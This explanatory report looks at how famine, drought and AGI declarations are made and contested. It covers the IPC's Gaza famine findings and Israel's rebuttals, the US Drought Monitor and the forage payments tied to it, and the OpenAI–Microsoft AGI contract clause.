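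### Gaza before the famine finding

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the committee reviewed the territory four times without classifying a famine before it eventually found one.

In March 2024 the IPC warned that famine was imminent in northern Gaza and likely to begin by the end of May. More aid came in between May and August, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*, and in June the committee concluded that the available evidence did not show a famine. It also rejected a FEWS NET analysis suggesting that famine might have begun in the north in April. FEWS NET had left out some commercial and privately arranged food deliveries, and the committee thought the rest of the evidence too uncertain. These decisions are evidence against the claim that the committee was looking for an excuse to declare famine.

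In November 2024, during an Israeli offensive in northern Gaza, the committee warned that famine was probably imminent there. On 23 December, FEWS NET issued an alert about North Gaza, the governorate north of Gaza City, where it assumed 65,000 to 75,000 people still lived. Jack Lew, the American ambassador to Israel, publicly called the alert irresponsible and said the true number was between 7,000 and 15,000. The US government, which funded FEWS NET, asked it to retract the alert, and FEWS NET did so within days.

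The population figure mattered because the same truckload of flour provides about seven times as much food per person for 10,000 people as for 70,000. Lew may well have been right about the number, but such an error calls for a corrected alert with the new figure, and a smaller population could still have been starving. Because the request came from the government that funded FEWS NET and was Israel's main ally, outsiders could not tell whether FEWS NET had fixed a mistake or given in to its funder. A ceasefire began in January 2025, before later evidence could settle the matter. FEWS NET went offline that month when the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and it was publishing again by June.

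### The finding of August 2025

The ceasefire collapsed in March 2025. Israel blocked almost all aid from early March to mid-May, according to The Korea Times' *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile* (2026). In May the IPC projected that 22% of Gaza's people would reach Phase 5. In an alert on 29 July, it said that most of the territory had passed the famine threshold for food and that Gaza City had passed the one for malnutrition, as reported in WBHM's *'Worst-case scenario of famine' unfolding in Gaza, warns U.N.-backed report*.

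The committee took up the case on 4 August and published its report, IPC Famine Review Committee (2025), on 22 August. It found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which contains Gaza City, for 1 July to 15 August.

| Test | Famine threshold | Evidence for Gaza Governorate |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 20% of households | 36% of 504 households reported very severe hunger in a July phone survey |
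| Malnutrition | 15% of young children, by arm measurement | Above 15%, and doubling about every four weeks |
| Deaths | 2 per 10,000 people a day | No survey for the period, so the committee inferred the rate |

The committee believed North Gaza was in a similar or worse state, but left it unclassified. It had 94 phone interviews from there, just above the IPC's minimum of about 90, but too little evidence on malnutrition. Farther south, Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis met the famine threshold for food but not the other two. The committee projected that both would be in famine by the end of September.

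### Testing Israel's objections

Israel rejected the finding on the day it came out. The IPC issued a formal response on 30 August. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli military body that oversees aid to Gaza, replied on 11 September with *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), which argued that the IPC's response had only added new problems.

Israel's foreign ministry wrongly accused the IPC of halving its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for Gaza alone. The 15% cut-off for arm measurements is part of the IPC's general rules, and every IPC analysis of Gaza since October 2023 had relied on arm measurements because no weight-and-height data existed.

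A better objection concerns how the committee applied the rule. A malnutrition rate above 15% by arm measurement doesn't by itself distinguish Phase 4 from Phase 5, and no survey had shown how arm measurements in Gaza relate to measurements of weight and height. The committee borrowed a ratio from surveys elsewhere in the Middle East, where weight and height identified 1.9 times as many malnourished children as arm measurement did. At that ratio, 15% by arm corresponds to 28.5% by weight and height, slightly under the 30% threshold. The shortfall matters less because the rate in Gaza Governorate was already above 15% and rising quickly, but the conversion is still rough.

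Health workers measured children at vaccination drives, feeding programmes and clinics, so the sample was not random. The committee argued that the figures were probably too low, since many of the children were receiving nutritional supplements. But children at clinics are more likely to be sick than other children, which would push the figures up. The mix may also have changed over the summer, as feeding programmes were running out of stock and reaching fewer children. If a larger share of the measurements then came from clinics, malnutrition would have appeared to rise faster than it did. The committee seems to have seen the problem, because it asked for better descriptions of the children in future screenings.

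Other evidence makes it unlikely that the rise was only an artefact. Malnutrition among pregnant and breastfeeding women was near or above 40% in all the areas measured, reported hunger had worsened since March, and recorded deaths from malnutrition accelerated in July.

**Deaths.** Israel said that the IPC had ignored its own test for mortality. The committee discussed the test over several pages, but the evidence on deaths is the weakest part of its finding. Gaza Governorate held about half of the territory's 2.1 million people, so the famine threshold there was roughly 210 deaths a day from starvation or from malnutrition and disease. In mid-August Gaza's health ministry recorded about six deaths a day from malnutrition in the whole territory.

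The committee gave good reasons to think that the ministry missed most such deaths. Many people died at home, hospitals had closed, and doctors described patients whose wounds would not heal because they were malnourished, but whose deaths were recorded as injuries. "The absence of data should not be interpreted as an absence of mortality," the committee wrote. Still, to meet the famine test, the true figure would have had to be about 35 times the recorded one. An earlier household survey cited by the committee found about twice as many deaths as the ministry had, but most of the deaths it counted were violent, and violent deaths don't count towards the famine test.

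The manual allows such an inference for a finding with reasonable evidence. FDD's *Israel Rebukes Gaza Famine Designation by Multi-Agency Global Body* (2025), from an American think tank critical of the IPC, noted that the committee had claimed "reasonable" rather than "solid" evidence. A fair reading is that Gaza Governorate had extreme hunger and fast-rising malnutrition, but nobody knows whether its death rate passed the threshold. De Zwarte and colleagues' criticism of the fixed threshold applies strongly here.

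The survey firm drew phone numbers at random from a list covering 80% of Gaza's households, and 64% of those it contacted completed the interview. Sampling error is too small to support the objection. With 504 households, the margin of error on a result of 36% is about four points either way, which leaves it far above the 20% threshold. In Khan Younis, where 22% of 225 households reported very severe hunger, the margin does include the threshold.

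Bias is harder to rule out, and the committee itself published two weaknesses in the data. People originally from North Gaza made up 43% of the sample, compared with 20% of the pre-war population. The IPC's technical staff thought that families spread across both northern governorates might explain the gap. A second survey, which re-interviewed households first reached in person around the start of the year, matched the pre-war pattern much better. The committee also noticed that two standard sets of food questions were giving different results, and asked agencies to check that their Arabic translations agreed.

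**Israeli aid figures.** COGAT has repeatedly complained that the IPC ignores its data on the food entering Gaza. In August 2025 the committee used those data, including a chart of deliveries by crossing point. It reached a different conclusion from COGAT because the famine tests measure what happens to people after food crosses the border. Much of the food went through a few distribution sites that the weakest people could not reach.

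The committee made its report easier to attack in one respect, by calling for "maximum pressure" to achieve a ceasefire and declaring that the time for debate has passed. Its members may have felt that it would be wrong to stay neutral in the circumstances. But a panel whose authority comes from technical review invites suspicion when it argues for a policy in the same document. By contrast, the NBER committee has never followed a recession announcement with advice on interest rates.

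### After the ceasefire

A new ceasefire began in October 2025, and in December the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was in famine. TRT World's *Gaza famine risk eases briefly, nearly 2M still face hunger crisis* reports the IPC's estimate that 77% of the population was in Phase 3 or worse from 16 October to 30 November, including more than 100,000 people still in Phase 5. The IPC expected the number in Phase 5 to fall to about 1,900 by April.

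The famine has no exact end date because the change of category fell in the two weeks between the August projection, which ran to 30 September, and the next analysis, which began on 16 October. North Gaza's malnutrition remained unclassified because analysts still lacked access to data, according to TRT Español's *Pese a leve alivio del hambre*.

Famine also had not spread as the committee projected. Critics can fairly count Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis as missed forecasts, though the committee had written in August that better access might keep them below the thresholds. The committee had also projected that malnutrition in Gaza Governorate would keep doubling until the end of September, when more than half of all young children would be malnourished, but exponential curves fitted to three months of data rarely hold for long.

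COGAT rejected the December report too, even though it ended the famine classification. By July 2026 the IPC had placed all five governorates in Phase 3 and found that acute malnutrition had fallen to an acceptable level. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements* that 59% of people were in Phase 3 or worse between mid-April and June, including about 212,000 in Phase 4. The IPC expected the share in Phase 3 or worse to reach 67% by December, according to the same report.

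Israel's foreign ministry responded that more than 1.8 million tons of food had entered Gaza since the ceasefire. If so, that is about three kilograms per person per day, and 600 grams of flour has enough calories for a day. A large inflow of food would fit the IPC's finding on malnutrition. It does not show that every family could afford a varied diet or that food reached everyone through shops and aid workers, so the two sides' figures may conflict less than their statements do. Halabi (2026) reported in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* that COGAT nonetheless called the method flawed.

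The figures UN officials used in November 2026 came from the same July projection. On 30 November the UN's humanitarian chief, Tom Fletcher, told the Security Council that 1.4 million people, or 67% of the population, would remain in Phase 3 or worse until the end of December. Elia (2026) adds in *La ONU alerta* that the World Food Programme had cut the number of people it helped in Gaza from 1.6 million to 1.1 million. The UN food agencies had lowered their alert level for the Palestinian territories earlier that month, but warned that the share of people in Phase 3 or worse could reach 90% if supplies were interrupted.

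### Fewer surveys everywhere

Famine findings can also fail because nobody funds the surveys they rely on. According to *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026*, a summary of the UN agencies' main annual report on hunger, the World Food Programme conducted 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before. FAO's emergency surveys fell from about 170,000 interviews to 118,000.

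Surveys that never take place do more damage than smaller surveys would. If every survey had shrunk by 30%, the margins of error would have grown by about a fifth, which analysts could accept. The World Bank's data blog reports that in March 2026, only two of the 18 countries in a regional round of hunger analysis in West and Central Africa had newly collected data to support it. The UN refugee agency and the UN migration agency had each cut their data staff by around 40%.

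The cuts have already distorted the global total. WFP USA's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) attributes most of the total's apparent fall in the 2026 report to missing data, as fewer countries had usable figures than at any time in a decade. CGD, a Washington think tank, points out that such surveys cost a tiny fraction of humanitarian spending and that donors with less money need them more to decide where to spend it.

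This also makes obstruction harder to identify. When most countries had regular surveys, missing data suggested that someone was keeping surveyors out. Now the data may be missing only because funding ran out, and a government that is blocking surveyors can give that as the reason.

### Blocking the data and disputing the method

The two kinds of pressure affected timing very differently. Keeping analysts from the data delayed the Zamzam finding by months and prevented any finding in Dilling and North Gaza. Such delays have no natural limit. The NBER committee can wait for the next GDP revision, but a survey missed during a siege is very hard to replace afterwards, especially if the people have died or fled.

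The dispute over method did not delay the Gaza finding. The committee finished its review 18 days after it began, and Israel's detailed rebuttal appeared three weeks after publication. The dispute may have weakened the finding's influence, since a government that wanted to do nothing could cite the rebuttal, but it also forced the IPC to explain its thresholds and samples in public. FEWS NET was more vulnerable because its critic was also its funder, and a dispute over one population figure led it to withdraw its alert within a week.

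In Gaza, the two kinds of pressure also reinforced each other. When COGAT rejected the December 2025 report, it cited "serious gaps" in data collection, according to a Reuters report carried by the Greek site Reporter.gr. The gaps were real, and the war had caused many of them, but Israel controlled who could enter Gaza to collect the missing data.

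## Drought declarations that trigger payments and powers

The IPC has no money of its own to release when it finds a famine. In the United States, a county's category on a weekly drought map can qualify its ranchers for federal payments without a politician declaring a drought. The map classifies current conditions, and Congress and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote the rules that tie payments to its categories. In other drought schemes, in the United States and abroad, governors and ministers make the declaration.

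### One author and more than 100 indicators

Since 1999 USDA has produced the US Drought Monitor with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and a drought research centre at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. They publish a new map every Thursday. According to the U.S. Drought Monitor's *What is the USDM?*, each map has a single lead author, who usually hands over after two weeks.

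The author starts from the previous week's map and downloads data from dozens of providers, with a cutoff at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, according to USDA Climate Hubs. Colorado Climate Center's *US Drought Monitor 101* (2026) counts more than 100 indicators, including rainfall, snowpack, streamflow, groundwater and damage to farms. More than 450 local experts also send advice. The author weighs all this without a formula, using convergence of evidence, the method IPC analysts use for the phases below famine.

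The categories do have numerical guides, which U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification* sets out. The last column refers to a rainfall index explained below.

| Category | Description | Percentile for most indicators | Standardized Precipitation Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Abnormally dry | 20 to 30 | −0.5 to −0.79 |
| D1 | Moderate drought | 10 to 20 | −0.8 to −1.29 |
| D2 | Severe drought | 5 to 10 | −1.3 to −1.59 |
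| D3 | Extreme drought | 2 to 5 | −1.6 to −1.99 |
| D4 | Exceptional drought | 0 to 2 | −2.0 or less |

The percentiles compare current readings in a place with past readings there at the same time of year. At the fifth percentile, only 5% of past readings were lower. D3 should therefore be equally rare in Arizona and Vermont, although Arizona will be much drier.

By custom, authors don't worsen an area by more than one category a week, so a county that dries out suddenly needs at least three maps to go from normal to D2. They also never change a published map. This means nobody has to return a drought payment because a rain gauge turned out to be faulty, but a county that was wrongly left out can't use corrected data to qualify later.

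### The Standardized Precipitation Index

The Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI), one of the most widely recommended drought measures, expresses how rare a given amount of rain is. Hoylman, Bocinsky and Jencso (2022) give the calculation in *Drought assessment has been outpaced by climate change*.

An analyst picks a period, such as the 30 days up to 1 August, and adds up the rain that fell in those days in each year on record. She then fits a curve to the yearly totals to estimate how likely each amount is. Rainfall can't go below zero but is occasionally very high, so a lopsided curve called the gamma distribution fits it better than a bell curve does. From the fitted curve she reads F(x), the probability of getting this year's total, x, or less. The last step is to find the point on a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has the same probability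 below it:

SPI = Φ⁻¹(F(x))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. An SPI of 0 means that half of years are drier.

Hoylman and colleagues ran one simulation with a gamma curve whose shape was 2.5 and whose rate was 0.03. If the totals are in millimetres, the average is 2.5 / 0.03, or about 83 mm. The curve gives an 8.7% chance of 25 mm or less, which corresponds to an SPI of −1.36. If only 25 mm fell this year, the place would therefore be in D2 on this indicator.

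Whether a county counts as in drought depends on the period measured. The Drought Monitor's short-term measures cover one to three months of rain, which matters most to grass and crops. Its long-term measures cover six months to five years, which matters more to reservoirs. After a wet month in a dry decade, the two will differ, and the map's author has to decide which colour to give the county.

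### From a category to a payment

The Livestock Forage Disaster Program pays ranchers for grazing lost to drought. It measures aid in units called "monthly payments", each worth 60% of a month's feed costs. Michigan State University's *Seven Michigan counties qualify for Livestock Forage Disaster payments* gives the 2025 value of one payment as $24.84 per beef cow. The table applies that rate to a herd of 100, using the current triggers from the U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Monitor Triggers*.

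| Drought in the county during the grazing period | Monthly payments | For 100 beef cows |
|---|---|---|
| D2 for at least 4 weeks | 1 | $2,484 |
| D2 for at least 7 weeks out of 8 | 2 | $4,968 |
| D3 at any time | 3 | $7,452 |
| D3 for at least 4 weeks, or D4 at any time | 4 | $9,936 |
| D4 for at least 4 weeks | 5 | $12,420 |

The first two rows are new. Ranchers used to need eight consecutive weeks of D2 to get a single monthly payment. On 8 July 2026, USDA (2026) announced the shorter wait, backdated to 1 January, under an act President Trump had signed a year earlier. The same eight weeks of D2 on the map therefore now pay twice as much as they did in 2025. People who want more drought aid can lobby Congress to lower the threshold, which is probably better than lobbying the people who draw the map, because everyone can see the result.

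The triggers still depend heavily on single judgments. Drought in any part of the county counts, so one week of D3 in one corner is worth nearly $5,000 more to this rancher than four weeks of D2. D3 can also trigger payment sooner. If a drought worsens by one category a week, the county reaches D3 on the fourth map but doesn't complete four weeks of D2 or worse until the sixth.

The same map triggers disaster designations, which make farmers in the county and bordering counties eligible for low-interest emergency loans. Under the regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, the Secretary of Agriculture designates a county if any part of it reaches D3 during the growing season, or stays in D2 for at least eight consecutive weeks. The Farm Service Agency's *Disaster Designation Process* (2012) introduced this "nearly automatic" route. When it took effect that July, 1,016 counties in 26 states qualified,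 according to USDA. Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Designates Multiple States as Natural Disaster Areas Due to Severe Drought* (2026) shows that the eight-week wait was still in force when USDA designated counties in five states that spring. A county in D2 can now qualify for forage payments a month before it is designated a disaster area.

This kind of drought designation doesn't require crop losses. The Farm Service Agency's factsheet *Emergency Disaster Designation Declaration Process* reports that many counties have received designations "even in years of record crop production". This rate of false alarms is tolerable for a loan programme because farmers still have to apply for the loans and repay them.

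Congress has since tied larger sums to the map. A programme of about $16.09 billion covers crop losses from several kinds of disaster, but drought losses qualify only in counties that had eight straight weeks of D2, or any D3 (Farm Service Agency, 2025). Another programme has paid livestock producers more than $1.289 billion for drought and wildfire. Each producer received 43.2% of their earlier forage payment (Farm Service Agency, 2026), so a rancher whose drought the map had not shown could miss both payments.

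### Pressure on the authors, and ranchers the map misses

Every map carries its author's name and contact details. In MPR News' *There's a lot at stake in the weekly U.S. drought map* (2018), David Simeral, one of the map's authors, called the job "a physically and emotionally draining process". He had to justify his decisions to politicians who wanted more federal aid and to the farmers who would receive it. By then, the forage programme had paid out $7 billion since 2011. The article describes no case in which this pressure changed a map.

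Map authors protect themselves partly by discounting what they hear from people with a stake in the outcome. They read ranchers' reports but won't change a drought category on those reports alone. Greene and Crimmins (2024), in *Experiences with Drought and the Livestock Forage Program in Arizona*, confirm that contributors to the map are wary of local reports because they can lead to payments. One rancher told them that his university had asked ranchers for monthly reports, which hadn't seemed to trigger anything.

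Greene and Crimmins interviewed seven ranchers and seven rangeland managers or climate specialists, and heard of errors in both directions. One rancher got three-quarters of an inch of rain in September and then none until March. He received no payment, even though he had missed the winter rain that brings up the spring grass. In other years the programme announced payments after good rains, and puzzled ranchers replied that they had plenty of feed and water. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this mismatch between an index and the actual loss.

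Drought is hard to map in Arizona. The map covers reservoirs and rivers as well as grass, and the counties are so large that heavy rain can fall at one end while the other stays dry. Weather stations are also scarce, especially on tribal land. Discounting local reports does the most harm in such places, because there is little other evidence. But if mapmakers relied on those reports, ranchers would have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

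Fourteen interviews are too few to show how often the map is wrong. Drought had also been so widespread that every Arizona county had qualified for payments at some point in the previous five years, which would have hidden many mismatches. IPM Newsroom's *Federal drought relief policies leave some farmers out to dry* reports that some experts think the map misses local conditions in the Midwest too, although payments of nearly $11,000 helped one Missouri farmer through a bad year.

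Greene and Crimmins suggest tying forage payments to satellite estimates of the amount of grass. USDA tried something similar for pasture insurance in the 2010s, ran into practical problems and switched to a rainfall index. Satellite estimates are still quite uncertain, but they measure forage, which is what the programme is meant to replace.

### When politicians declare the drought

A governor can ask the Secretary of Agriculture to designate a county that hasn't qualified through the drought map. The county normally has to show that it lost at least 30% of one crop, and county and state boards review the evidence before the Secretary decides. Requiring proof of loss reduces false alarms, but it delays the designation until after the crop has failed, just as requiring a count of deaths delays a famine declaration.

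Governors also declare state drought emergencies, often using the Drought Monitor as part of the evidence. California's emergency law has no rainfall threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom declared a drought emergency in two counties in April 2021 and extended it to the whole state by October. The declaration allowed him to suspend state rules that would slow the response. Towns with failing wells could get help faster, while some farmers faced orders to stop taking water from rivers.

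Deciding when the emergency was over proved difficult. Two wet winters refilled the reservoirs, but in September 2024 Newsom ended the emergency in only 19 of the state's 58 counties. He had reason to keep it in the others. Three months earlier, Smith (2024) had reported in *The U.S. Drought Monitor is a critical tool for the arid West* that groundwater was still depleted, even though the map showed most of California out of the worst categories. Smith also notes that the map never put Southern California in D4 over a 23-year period in which millions of people around Los Angeles came under their strictest water restrictions ever. A governor can take account of shortages that the map misses, but without a rule for ending an emergency, he can also keep exceptional powers for years.

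In India, state governments declare drought, and a declaration can bring in money from the central government's disaster fund. By declaring drought, a state also commits itself to relief work and admits that farmers are in trouble. States therefore have reasons both to exaggerate droughts and to deny them. In May 2016 the Supreme Court criticised Bihar, Gujarat and Haryana for their reluctance to acknowledge drought, and ordered the central government to revise its drought manual.

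Until then, states could rely heavily on local officials' estimates of how far the harvest had fallen short. The *Manual for Drought Management*, issued that December, made poor rainfall the first test. A state then had to show the effects in measured indicators, such as the area sown, satellite readings of vegetation, soil moisture and water levels, and check the result in a sample of villages. Only a "severe" drought qualified for the central fund. The rules made it harder to claim a drought that hadn't happened, but several states complained that they also excluded real ones. The central government wrote the rules that decided when it had to pay, so it had an interest in making them strict.

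Under Australia's Exceptional Circumstances policy, farmers could get drought aid only if the drought was of a kind expected once in 20 to 25 years and farm incomes had fallen severely for more than a year. State governments usually applied on behalf of a region, an advisory council assessed the case, and the federal minister decided. If the minister approved, farmers in the region could claim income support and subsidies on their interest payments.

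In 2009 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, recommended ending these declarations. It found that most farmers in declared areas managed without help. The interest subsidies went to farmers with debts, so those who had saved for a drought got less than those who had borrowed. Farmers just outside a boundary got nothing, however dry their land was. The last declarations lapsed in 2012, and the government later introduced income support based on a farming household's needs. This support is paid whether or not there is a drought, so, like Scotland's winter heating payment, it requires no declaration.

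### What counts as normal when the climate changes

A drought threshold set to be crossed once in 20 years will be crossed more often if the climate becomes drier. Suppose yearly rainfall follows a bell curve and the threshold marks the driest 5% of past years, which puts it 1.645 standard deviations below the old average. If the average falls by half a standard deviation and the spread doesn't change, the threshold is only 1.145 standard deviations below the new average, and about 12.6% of years, or one in eight, fall below it.

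The effect is proportionally larger for the rarer categories.

| Category or worse | Share of past years | Share after the average falls |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 30% | 49% |
| D1 | 20% | 37% |
| D2 | 10% | 22% |
| D3 | 5% | 12.6% |
| D4 | 2% | 6% |

Something like this has happened in the American West. Smith describes a study in the journal *AGU Advances* that found parts of California had been in D4 18% of the time, nine times the intended share. Under the bell-curve model, the average would have to fall by about 1.1 standard deviations to produce that share. But drought persists from one week to the next, so one or two long droughts can dominate a short record. The Drought Monitor also began just as the Southwest was entering its driest 22 years in at least 1,200. The 18% figure is therefore good evidence that D4 has stopped being rare there, but weaker evidence of how often it will occur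 in future.

Hoylman and colleagues argue that drought measures should use the most recent 30 years as a moving baseline, because farmers live in today's climate, not that of the 1930s. When they simulated a stable climate, extending the record from 30 to 90 years reduced the typical error in the SPI from 0.16 to 0.08. But when they simulated the changing rainfall at Clemson, South Carolina, the same extension increased the error from 0.18 to 0.49. D2 spans only 0.3 on the index, so an error of 0.49 can easily put a place in the wrong category.

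The choice of baseline could decide whether a rancher is paid. In the earlier example, 25 mm of rain gave an SPI of −1.36 against an average of 83 mm. If the average over the last 30 years were 69 mm and the curve had the same shape, 25 mm would give an SPI of −1.16, which falls in category D1, where ranchers receive no payment.

*Period of Reference and Normals in Drought Assessment* (2023), a federal review from the National Integrated Drought Information System, cautions that thirty years may be too short a baseline to capture a region's natural swings. The years from 1970 to 1999 were wet in the West, so the following decade looks exceptionally dry by comparison, although its soil moisture was similar to that of the 1930s and 1950s. If a natural drought lasts for decades, its dry years will gradually become part of a moving baseline, and the drought will count as normal while people are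 still short of water.

Mark Svoboda, who co-founded the Drought Monitor, told Smith that nobody yet knows whether the West has become permanently drier or will turn wet again, as it has after past droughts lasting decades. He also pointed out that if the map's definition of normal changed, all the policies tied to the map would have to change too.

The present practice also lacks a consistent long baseline. NOAA explains the percentiles as a comparison with 100 years of history, but according to NIDIS the mapmakers use whatever record each dataset has. These records range from only a few years for some satellite measures to more than a century for some weather stations. For part of the evidence behind each map, the baseline has in effect already been updated, because older data don't exist.

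Updating would also move money between regions. Hoylman and colleagues compared the full record with the latest 30 years at weather stations across the country. In the Southwest and Southeast, droughts tend to look worse against the full record than against the latest 30 years, so ranchers there would probably lose payments after an update. In the Midwest and Pacific Northwest, where rainfall has increased, droughts look milder against the full record, so farmers would probably gain.

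Neither baseline suits every purpose. A recent baseline fits emergency aid, which is meant for unusual bad luck. A payment that arrives most years is a subsidy for ranching in a dry place. But under a recent baseline, ranchers would lose help because their land had become permanently drier, just when they might need money to sell up or change their business. Jason Smerdon, a climate scientist who worked on the *AGU Advances* study, told Smith that a region always in the worst category has "a different kind of emergency", one that short-term relief can't solve.

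More elaborate statistics might help. *Drought Assessment in a Changing Climate* (Lisonbee, Nielsen-Gammon and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 18 proposed indices that use the whole record but allow for change over time, though someone still has to decide how much of the change is a lasting trend. In August 2024 NIDIS offered up to $4 million for research on better indicators.

A 2026 report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommends a new framework that treats short-term monitoring and emergency response separately from long-term planning for water and a changing climate, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S. Needs New Drought Assessment Framework as Droughts Become More Severe*. Officials could then say that a region is having a normal year by recent standards and is also running out of water. USDA has halved the wait for a first payment in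 D2, and half a standard deviation of drying would make D2 more than twice as common.

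## Declarations already made about AI: the AGI clause and developers' risk thresholds

Companies with a large stake in the result have had the power to make two kinds of declaration about AI. In 2019 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, signed a contract with Microsoft under which valuable commercial rights depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most work better than people can. For years OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived. AI developers also judge for themselves when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. By contrast, American ranchers can receive money when their county reaches a drought category, but they don't draw the drought map.

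### AGI in the 2019 contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for research, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company could license any given technology but did not have to. Microsoft was therefore buying into OpenAI's work up to the arrival of AGI, and nobody could tell in advance when that would be.

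OpenAI's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The 36-page contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a different definition. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a repost of a news item from The Verge, quotes it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

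A system could pass one test and fail the other. An AI that proved theorems and designed drugs better than any scientist might be unable to nurse a patient or repair a roof, and much paid work is of that kind. The contract's definition is closer to something an economist could measure, but the quoted wording leaves unclear whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages. It also includes no indicator to watch and no period for which the system must keep outperforming people.

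Somebody therefore had to judge when OpenAI had reached AGI, and in 2023 VentureBeat reported OpenAI's position that the six members of its nonprofit board would do so. Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had, but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred it from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own, so it would have had trouble replacing what it lost.

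### The reported $100 billion test

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial condition to the AGI clause (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

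The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as adding to the older definition, not replacing it. On that reading, a very profitable chatbot would not have qualified unless it also outperformed people at most economically valuable work. The condition protected Microsoft from an early declaration, but it could also have delayed a correct one, since a system might transform the economy while competition kept its owner's profits low.

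When and how AGI could be declared depended on the meaning of "able to generate". If OpenAI had to earn the money first, the declaration would have come very late. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Even if it had made $25 billion that year and every year after, it would not have reached $100 billion until the end of 2032. If the ability to earn the money was enough, somebody had to forecast the profits of a new technology, and the companies would have had reasons to prefer different forecasts. The NBER committee refuses to use forecasts even though its members gain nothing from the date of a recession.

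### Who gained from an early date

OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so could free it from obligations to Microsoft. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, describes reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI would use a high-performing model as an excuse to declare AGI prematurely. Windows Central mentions unconfirmed claims that OpenAI had considered doing this with a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would have been a weak basis for a declaration, because programming is only one occupation.

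Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and owes Microsoft 20% of it until AGI is declared. Declaring AGI a month earlier would save OpenAI about $830 million and cost Microsoft the same amount. Few people could judge a vague definition fairly with that much money at stake.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It needed Microsoft's computers, and a declaration that most researchers thought absurd would probably have led to a lawsuit. Microsoft had a strong interest in delay but no vote. The arrangement was much more likely to produce a false declaration than a late one, although OpenAI never used the clause.

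### An expert panel that could only say no

The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Some of Microsoft's rights no longer depended on AGI, but several still did.

| Subject | Before AGI | After AGI |
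|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | Microsoft receives a share | The sharing agreement ends |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights to them, until 2030 at the latest | Those rights end |
| OpenAI's models and products | Microsoft has rights to them through 2032 | No change |
| Access to OpenAI's models for software developers | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Azure loses its exclusivity |
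| AGI that Microsoft develops with OpenAI's technology | Limits on computing power apply | The limits end |

Nolan was right to call the panel a win for Microsoft, since it could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI prematurely. But under the published terms, the panel acts only after OpenAI declares AGI, so if OpenAI had built AGI and not announced it, the panel would have had nothing to verify. The IPC guards against that problem by letting others start a famine review when a national working group can't agree.

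Delaying an AGI declaration might have suited both companies at times. Microsoft would have kept its share of the revenue, and OpenAI would have avoided the risk of alarming governments and the public. Microsoft's new stake also narrowed the conflict between them a little, because as a shareholder it could expect to own about 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI no longer had to pay it.

The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, so outsiders couldn't check its independence or predict its decisions. Neither chief executive seemed to think much of the concept. The Decoder notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed a deal that depended on it. If he was right, the term was also a poor basis for a contract.

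### What changed in April 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they announced new terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The total would be capped, at $38 billion according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

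Many people concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Willison wrote that it was, "as far as I can tell", and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded the same from the same phrase in OpenAI's announcement. Both were inferring this, because the announcement never mentions AGI. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms on its own blog.

The inference is very strong for the payments, since AGI would plainly count as technological progress, and strong for Azure's exclusivity, which the new terms ended. It is weaker for OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to those methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030. The April announcement mentions neither those rights nor the panel, so the panel could still have a small formal role.

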